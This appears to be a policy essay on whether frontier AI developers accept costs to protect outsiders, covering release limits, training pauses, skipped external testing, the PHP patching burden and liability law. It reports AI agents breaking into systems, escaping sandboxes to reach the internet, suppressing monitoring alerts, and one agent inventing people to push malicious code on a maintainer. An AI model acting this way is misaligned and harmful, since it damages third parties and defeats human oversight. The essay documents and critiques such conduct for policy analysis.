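Anthropic gave up revenue more visibly on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, but did not put it on general sale. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* quotes the company calling the model "strikingly capable" of finding and exploiting flaws in software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had evidence for this, as the model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's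 *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Organisations could use the model only by invitation, through a programme called Project Glasswing, whose launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The AI vendor WaveSpeed reports that Anthropic also admitted more than 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The stated reason for limiting access was to give defenders a head start. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) explains that these organisations could strengthen their own code and share what they learned.

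Anthropic said it did not plan to make this model generally available, but that it eventually wanted customers to have models of the same class. On 28 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported that the company had made "swift progress" on safeguards, and the safer version came out in June, only two or three months after Anthropic's statement. Anthropic has since split the line in two. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* explains that Fable 5.1, on general sale since 1 September, is the same model as Mythos 5.1, but it declines high-risk requests in cybersecurity and the life sciences or hands them to a weaker model. Only vetted organisations get Mythos 5.1. Anthropic can therefore sell most of the model's capabilities to everyone, which is a much smaller sacrifice than withholding the model.

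Even the original restriction cost Anthropic less than it might seem. The fan site Claude Fast lists the partners' price as $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. The public later paid $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1. The credits also cost Anthropic less than $100 million if it prices its models above what they cost to run. Describing a product as too dangerous to sell also advertises its power to future customers. If Anthropic was short of computing power in April, it may not have been able to serve many more customers anyway. It probably accepted a net cost for a few months, but nobody outside the company can say how large.

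Anthropic lost some sales involuntarily when US export controls made the next version, Mythos 5, unavailable for a time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored access for a set of American organisations after the government approved. Because the government imposed these losses, they are not evidence that Anthropic accepts a duty to bear such costs.

The head start plausibly made outsiders safer, because a flaw that Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes is fixed for everyone who installs the update. But there is no count of any attacks it prevented. A small clinic benefits only if its software comes from an invited organisation, or from someone who learned from one, and if the clinic keeps that software up to date.

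OpenAI made a comparable decision about Astra in August, when it slowed the model's development and limited its first release. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the development of one of its models because of the model's hacking abilities.

A company can also keep a model internal for reasons that have little to do with outsiders. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended only for internal use. Anthropic forgoes revenue from such a model but still benefits from using it, and the July break-in showed that models can harm outsiders before anyone sells them.

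### Pauses after the summer's incidents

Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI paused for two weeks, was only part of the work it stopped in the summer. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, it halted its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. In its August statement, OpenAI said many jobs involving Astra were still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer products continued, so the pause did not directly interrupt the company's income.

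OpenAI soon had to stop again. In September, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company also disclosed that agents had entered government websites without authorisation. It paused training of its most capable models for about a month, and during that time it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", because it had become more persistent at finishing tasks and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

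The September incident suggests that the safeguards OpenAI added in August were not enough, although there might have been more incidents without them. There is better evidence that the longer pause was useful. Before resuming in October, OpenAI had its strongest models attack the new barriers, which exposed gaps that might otherwise have been found on someone else's servers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists these gaps, including ways to escape from sealed-off virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways for supposedly separate tasks to communicate.

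Anthropic had also paused some work, but did not say so until 31 August. After its models took unauthorised actions in July, it stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that it shut down its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and that some were still closed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the company had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Reassigning them is one of the clearer sacrifices on record, because they could have been building things to sell. The pause had no obvious effect on Anthropic's products, as the company released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the day after announcing it. They might have come out earlier without the pause, but Anthropic's planned release dates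 are not public.

Both companies also had selfish reasons to pause. OpenAI's agents had broken into one of its own clusters, so some of the new security protects OpenAI itself. Both companies were preparing to go public, and Nolan observes that they seemed to be competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. Gizmodo complained more harshly that the companies could pose as champions of safety without taking any meaningful initiative.

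That seems too harsh. The pauses partly overlapped, so neither company lost as much ground to the other as it would have by stopping alone. But OpenAI announced its pause almost two weeks before Anthropic disclosed its own, so it probably could not count on this and took a greater competitive risk than the outcome suggests. A fairer criticism is that both companies acted only after their models had attacked someone. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were "a good first step" but that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that others can verify. Anthropic's six-week delay to a new model, announced on 30 November, is too recent to judge.

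### A test that did not happen

Cuts to testing are harder to document because companies rarely announce them. The clearest case is Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released without first giving it to AISI for the usual tests. Anthropic has not publicly explained why, according to The Next Web.

eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that AISI had just recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs when Anthropic kept the new model from it. The previous model, Mythos 5, was involved in 17 of the actions. In one run, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a genuine open-source project and invented people to urge its maintainer to accept the change, but a human rejected the code. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the tests did not show how the model behaves for ordinary customers,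 but the results were a good reason to test the next version.

The missing test does not prove that Anthropic tested the model less overall, and only vetted organisations could use the model. Anthropic had also stopped some outside cybersecurity tests after the July incidents, which might partly explain the omission. If so, it is harder to say what a careful developer should have done. An outside test can endanger third parties, as the maintainer of that open-source project discovered, but cancelling one leaves everyone else knowing less about the model. Skipping the test may have saved Anthropic some time, but it deprived the people who rely on AISI of an independent check.

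### The PHP flaws and the work of patching

AI progress has created work for some people who had no part in developers' decisions. In early August, researchers at the security firm Calif, using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, found a way to take over machines that run PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of the world's websites. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) describes how a small group then worked in secret for about ten weeks on a repair. The repair changed some 200 files and needed more than 10,000 lines of new code.

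News of the flaws leaked on 20 October, the day before the official fix was released. Their reference numbers appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own working attack. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* that several security companies saw attempts to exploit the flaws before PHP released its patches. Website operators around the world had to update in a hurry, and some, including government agencies and media organisations, took their sites offline. Popular AI (2026) notes in *PHP2Shell* that they did this as a precaution and that the downtime is not evidence that they had been hacked. By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted.

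These flaws affect every version of PHP since 2012, and AI did not create them. An engineer at the security company Tolmo had reported two problems in the same part of the code in 2024, after an audit for a previous employer, but one was recorded as only a crash. He writes in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them* that three teams independently turned the flaw into a working attack within six weeks in 2026. He says the code had not changed but had become less costly to examine. Tolmo sells security tools and gains from alarm about this, but three independent discoveries are good evidence that others would soon have found the flaw.

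This makes it difficult to say whether AI developers transferred a risk to website operators. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that advanced AI found the flaws before attackers did. If that is right, Calif's work left the operators better off, even though it gave them a difficult week. But they needed help so urgently partly because AI companies had made attacks cheaper for everyone. Operators who would otherwise have had years to replace old code now have days, and the AI companies do not pay for the overtime this requires.

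The total cost can be large even if each operator's cost is small. If a million operators each spent an hour on the update, at $50 an hour, the total would be $50 million, more than twelve times what Anthropic donated to open-source security groups through Project Glasswing. The figures for the operators are invented, but PHP runs on far more than a million websites.

Hurried repairs can also cause failures. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA). *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. The NSA outage has the clearest link to AI, though an indirect one.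 Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems, including some at the NSA, unable to "come back up". The agency itself referred to scheduled routine maintenance. This evidence does not justify counting the grounded flights or delayed bank payments among the harms of AI.

Patching will probably remain a burden. In the same month, Calif used AI to help find a flaw in Java, another widely used language, and American authorities urged organisations to install the fix. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them. As long as that is true, developers that sell the ability to find flaws will leave much of the repair work to others.

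### How far to trust the companies' accounts

Most of what the public knows about these sacrifices comes from the companies that made them. Their admissions, such as OpenAI's statement that its monitors did not cover the July test, are fairly credible because a company has little reason to invent a failure. OpenAI's claim to have incurred "great cost" deserves more caution, since it flatters the company.

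Companies also choose when to disclose what they have done. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had paused part of its training after the July incidents. The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic had closed only the riskier environments, but anyone who read only the first would have had the wrong impression.

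The bigger problem is that companies announce the precautions they take but seldom mention those they reject. A list of known cases therefore makes developers look more willing to bear costs than they are. The list below also covers only two developers' decisions, so readers can't infer from it how Google, Meta or xAI behave.

| Case | Cost | Who paid | Risk it was meant to reduce | Evidence that it did | Sacrifice or good business? |
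|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weapons classifiers, 2025–26 | 23.7% more computing at first, probably under 1% later; some wrongful refusals | Anthropic and the users it refused | Help with making weapons | Good results in Anthropic's own tests | A real cost in 2025, a slight one in 2026 |
| Limited release of Mythos Preview, from April 2026 | Two or three months of general sales; credits and $4 million in donations | Anthropic and customers who had to wait | Attacks through software flaws | Plausible, but no count of attacks prevented | Probably a net cost, of unknown size |
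| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | OpenAI | Break-ins by its own agents | Weak, as another incident followed in September | Some of each |
| OpenAI's second pause and the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, from September 2026 | About a month of training; a later release | OpenAI and waiting customers | Unauthorised actions by its models | Tests found gaps in the new barriers before training resumed | Probably a net cost, though it also protected OpenAI |
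| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | Several weeks of higher-risk training | Anthropic | Unauthorised actions by its models | New monitoring, but no published measure of its effect | Some of each |
| Anthropic's six-week delay, announced November 2026 | Six weeks of sales of a new model | Anthropic and waiting customers | Security risks from the model | Too early to tell | Too early to tell |
| No AISI test of Mythos 5.1 before release, September 2026 | Loss of an independent check | People who rely on AISI's tests | None known | None | No known sacrifice by Anthropic |
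| Patching PHP, October 2026 | Urgent updates and sites taken offline | PHP's maintainers and website operators | Takeover of web servers | The patches fix the flaws where operators install them | A cost to outsiders, who also gained from the repair |

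## Does paying for harm afterwards meet the duty?

A developer that leaves work for others could offer to pay for it. For example, OpenAI could reimburse Hugging Face for the hours its staff spent rebuilding machines. If developers always paid such bills in full, outsiders might seem to have nothing left to complain about, and each developer could choose between taking precautions and paying for the harm afterwards.

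A developer *reduces* a risk by making harm less likely or less severe. It *compensates* people by making up for harm they have already suffered. A court *punishes* a developer by imposing a cost on it for doing wrong, whether or not the money reaches a victim. In the July break-in, running the monitors would have reduced the risk, paying for the clean-up would compensate Hugging Face, and a fine would punish OpenAI. Any of these can happen without the others. The shipowner in the Minnesota case owed the dock's owner $500 even though his captain had acted sensibly. A drunk driver who gets home safely deserves a fine but owes nobody compensation.

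### May a developer impose a risk if it pays in full?

The case for saying yes is that a company that must pay for all the harm it causes has good reason to prevent it. A developer facing $2 million in expected damages will spend $1 million to prevent the harm without a regulator ordering it to. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil adds that developers know their own systems better than regulators do. He thinks that if AI's benefits are much larger than its risks, developers and their customers can afford to pay for the harm and continue at roughly the same pace. Liability would slow them down only when the expected harm approached the benefits, which is when society should want it to.

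Money cannot compensate the dead, as Nozick recognised. Even where it can repair the harm, a company that expects to pay for damage will take only the precautions that cost less than the harm they are expected to prevent, which is the Hand formula. A gross disproportion test may require much more, because it demands each precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If developers owe outsiders that much care, paying in full afterwards does not meet the duty.

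Developers also rarely pay in full for the harm their models cause. If only one victim in five can show which model harmed her, the developer in the first example expects to pay $400,000 instead of $2 million, and the $1 million precaution no longer saves it money. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024) that a victim may never learn that a criminal used AI to steal her bank password.

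For small financial losses that are easy to trace, prompt payment comes close to meeting the duty, but it doesn't excuse skipping an easy precaution. A man who breaks his neighbour's window every week and always pays for the glass still wrongs her if he could prevent the damage by turning his practice net round.

### How courts assign the cost now

People harmed by someone they have no contract with usually have to sue under *tort law*, which in the United States is made mostly by state judges. The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that *negligence* is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. A company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, and it must pay when this failure injures someone or damages property.

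In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues described a hypothetical case in which researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes from the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the developer could plausibly be liable for careless containment. They also noted that courts treat failure to follow an industry's usual safety practices as strong evidence of negligence, so the precautions some developers take can raise the standard for the rest.

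An outsider must prove both that the developer was careless and that the carelessness itself caused her loss. For example, she might show that the developer would have held back the model if it had run a test it skipped. OpenAI's own calculation that its current monitors would have caught the attack early could help Hugging Face prove causation.

Negligence law also gives little protection against purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that malfunctions and repeatedly enters a company's database. It destroys nothing, but the company spends a great deal on understanding the threat and protecting itself. He thinks tort law currently offers that company no remedy. Hugging Face's loss was similar, though it also had to rebuild compromised machines. He suggests that courts could require developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be crimes if a person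 did them. He would also let a jury infer negligence from a clear malfunction, so that victims wouldn't have to pay to find experts to explain what the developer did wrong.

*Product liability* covers harm from defective products, and in some states a victim can win without proving carelessness. Courts have mostly not treated software as a product unless it is part of a physical object. Product liability also usually applies only when a company has sold or distributed something, so it would not help people harmed by a model that a developer uses only internally.

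Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities makes a company pay for harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. It applies to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. They are reluctant to add new activities to the list.

| Rule | What an outsider must show | Could it cover the July break-in? |
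|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer took too little care, and this caused the harm | Possibly, but much of Hugging Face's loss was working time |
| Product liability | A defective product caused the harm | Probably not, because OpenAI had not sold the model |
| Strict liability | An abnormally dangerous activity caused the harm | Only if a court added AI to the list and allowed claims for this kind of loss |

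### Is advanced AI like dynamite?

Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He argues that courts examine conduct too narrowly in negligence cases. When a driver hits someone with a large car, the court asks whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. A court might likewise ask whether a developer ran the usual tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all. Since nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, a developer could follow the best existing practice and still impose great risk on others.

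Ramakrishnan replies that courts do ask the wider question. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2014 that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or ought to know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, a judge wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. He seems to be right that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. But the victim would have to persuade a jury that the decision was unreasonable, and the developer employs many of the people who understand the evidence.

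His main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but collect only part of the benefit. Suppose a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft. Even the narrower rule for abnormally dangerous activities could lead developers to withhold abilities that help many people. This weakens Weil's claim that worthwhile AI could always earn enough to cover the harm it causes. A hospital that avoids an attack because someone else's model found a flaw in its software may never pay that model's developer anything.

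*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) revived the argument for strict liability a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, argues that no safeguard can fully remove the risk that advanced models pose to computer systems. He says strict liability would spare juries from working out what careful AI research looks like and stop companies from leaving their costs to the public. He accepts that courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical injury and property damage, not to stolen data or lost money, and suggests that state legislatures could extend it.

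Porcaro calls the July test "a perfect example", but also says that OpenAI ran it with few safeguards, which makes it a better example of possible negligence. The argument for strict liability is that danger remains even when everyone is careful, and a test run without monitors is weak evidence of this.

### Why the largest harms go unpaid

No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. If a developer worth $500 billion causes a loss of $5 trillion, the victims can recover at most a tenth of their losses.

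This also affects how careful the developer is beforehand. Suppose it has a 1% chance of causing that loss. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer expects to pay only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. A safeguard that halves the risk would prevent $25 billion of expected harm and save the developer $2.5 billion. If the safeguard costs $3 billion, a developer that cares only about money will leave it out.

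Ramakrishnan gives an example of how large the gap can be. A developer with $5 billion in assets might cause $200 billion of damage, and can choose between three safety programmes. He supplies the costs and probabilities, and the other figures are calculated from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | What the developer expects to pay in damages | Developer's total cost |
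|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is by far the best when harm to everyone is counted, but under strict liability the basic one is cheapest for the developer. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a careful company can escape liability altogether. If courts would clear a developer that adopted the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million for the programme and owe no damages, which is cheaper than the basic programme.

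He thinks negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on his own figures that incentive is too weak. Even a developer that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million, so spending $200 million to avoid the risk of losing all its assets would not be worthwhile.

Liability can even make a company more reckless after a disaster. A developer that expects a lawsuit to bankrupt it has little left to lose, so it may take new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

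### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers for dangerous incidents that end without catastrophe. Courts can already award *punitive damages*, which are payments beyond the victim's loss that punish especially bad conduct and deter others. He would have courts award them when a small harm shows that the developer had risked an enormous one.

In Weil's example, a company asks an AI system to run a drug trial. The system has trouble finding volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the incident also shows that the system will deceive people to reach a goal, and a more capable system with the same fault might do far greater damage. Weil would also make the company pay for taking that risk.

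The size of the award depends on how many near misses people expect for each catastrophe:

*extra damages per near miss = harm the company could not pay for ÷ near misses per catastrophe*

The developer worth $500 billion would leave $4.5 trillion of a $5 trillion loss unpaid. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, it should pay an extra $4.5 billion for each near miss, which it can afford. If there are only ten, it should pay an extra $450 billion for each, which is nearly everything it owns. Weil therefore accepts that the scheme works only when near misses are much more common than catastrophes, and says governments may otherwise need to approve models before release.

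No court could estimate this ratio with any confidence today. A judge who thought there might be anywhere from 100 to 10,000 near misses per catastrophe could justify awarding anything from $450 million to $45 billion for the same incident. Weil himself mentions models clever enough to behave well until they can do serious damage. The scheme also works badly for these models, because they might cause no near misses.

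### Would developers stop looking for risks?

Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that every form of liability can discourage companies from testing their products for dangers. Testing creates documents that a victim's lawyers can use to show that the product can cause the injury and that the company knew it, which may lead to punitive damages. A company that never tested is harder to sue, and makers of toxic chemicals have also been tempted not to test. The problem is worse for AI because companies hold most of the knowledge about its dangers, and governments depend on them to find and report new ones.

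Strict liability would reduce a company's incentive to stay ignorant, because the victim would not have to prove what the company knew. But it would give the company even more reason to avoid evidence of what caused the harm. Ramakrishnan compares offering a model through a company's own servers, which can record how people use it, with letting anyone download it. Victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to show that the attacker used a downloaded model, so the developer may be less likely to be held liable for the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, a jury could still find the decision to allow downloads unreasonable.

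Weil's proposal would make the problem worse, since a developer that reported a near miss could become liable for billions of dollars. That is a reason to combine it with a strong duty to report. Ramakrishnan suggests that developers could owe extra damages if they failed to investigate and disclose harm, or if they had not hired independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, their directors could be personally liable for not having hired such experts. He doubts that these rules would fully offset the incentive to avoid looking for harm, and concludes that independent bodies need legal power to check developers' safety work before anyone is hurt.

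### Contracts, insurance and taxes

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, would rely more on contracts. American software companies have long disclaimed nearly all liability in their contracts, and Ball expects courts to start overriding such terms for AI. He fears that broad tort liability would slow innovation and reward a few lucky claimants. He proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each business that uses an AI agent. The developer might cover most of the risk for a florist but much less for a hospital, and lawmakers could set minimum terms. In return, the law would shield developers from tort claims.

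This could work well between a developer and its customers, who can compare terms and go elsewhere, but outsiders have no such choice. A reader who replied to Ball pointed out that outsiders have signed nothing, and that what they would accept in a negotiation depends on what they could claim if no deal were reached. Ball says that contracts could include payments to third parties. But if two companies can set a stranger's compensation and also take away her right to sue, they will be tempted to set it very low. Ball concedes that his system is probably unsuitable for catastrophic risks, and suggests that developers might eventually share those through pooled insurance like the nuclear industry's.

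Insurance can ensure that victims are paid, but whether it makes a developer more careful depends on which precautions the insurer can check. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, so the premium is about $100 million. Monitoring that costs $20 million would halve the risk. If the insurer can check that the monitoring is running, it can halve the premium, and the developer saves $30 million overall. If the insurer can't check, the premium stays the same, and the developer is $20 million worse off for monitoring. Insurers do not yet have reliable ways to measure these risks. A general-purpose model can also cause harm in so many ways that Ramakrishnan doubts insurers could easily cover them all.

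A law can help compensate victims while giving companies less reason to prevent accidents. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of an American nuclear accident to recover money, but caps what the operators owe. Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people. Nuclear regulators can also write rules that keep a power station safe, and he doubts that anyone could yet write such rules for advanced AI.

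A government could tax developers for a risk whether or not it led to harm. In the example of the $5 trillion loss, a tax equal to the expected harm would be $50 billion. A safeguard that halved the risk would save the developer $25 billion, ten times what it would save under liability. But the government would need a credible estimate of the risk. Computing power is much easier to measure, and a tax on it could raise money for safety research, as Jones suggested for AI chips. Such a tax would not reward a developer for using its computers safely, and it could even discourage monitoring, which also uses computing power, unless safety work were exempt.

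### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled the public and knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls this a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that harms or endangers the community at large. The state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

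Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. These remedies go beyond compensation, which might be small because Hugging Face's losses were modest. Changing the practices would reduce future risk, and giving up the profits would mean OpenAI gained nothing by skipping precautions. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) says that the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

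OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its published reports and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The first point would help OpenAI if it had taken about as much care as its rivals, but all of them could have taken too little.

The suit also gives some support to Ramakrishnan's worry about disclosure. Bonta cites OpenAI's report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. He accuses the company of a lack of transparency while relying on what it chose to publish. A state can't ignore public evidence, but other developers will notice that these reports were used in a lawsuit.

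### New rules in Europe and bills in Congress

The European Union has had product liability rules since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the revised directive into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will then be liable under the directive for harm to people, even if it was not at fault, but not for money they lose. The new rules could therefore help a patient injured by a defective agent, but would do little for a company in Hugging Face's position.

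The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament asked for new ones. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that we hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and she wants a law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the EU's AI Act is already a full rulebook. But letting regulators fine a developer does not by itself compensate the developer's victims. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, says that several members of the Parliament see a gap in protection when companies run harmful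 experiments. OpenAI's Sam Altman has also suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

In the United States, several proposals would widen liability. The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in 2025, would let people sue AI developers under rules modelled on product liability. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Their bill may struggle to pass, since Hawley's call for regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for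 injured people to sue. California has already passed a law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

Another Senate proposal could strengthen prevention but weaken compensation. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators were considering a *duty of care* under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) adds that the draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws. Checking precautions in advance would address the risk of harm too large for any company to pay for. But if the override extended to ordinary tort claims, which mostly rest on state law, injured outsiders could lose their main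 route to compensation unless Congress gave them a new one.
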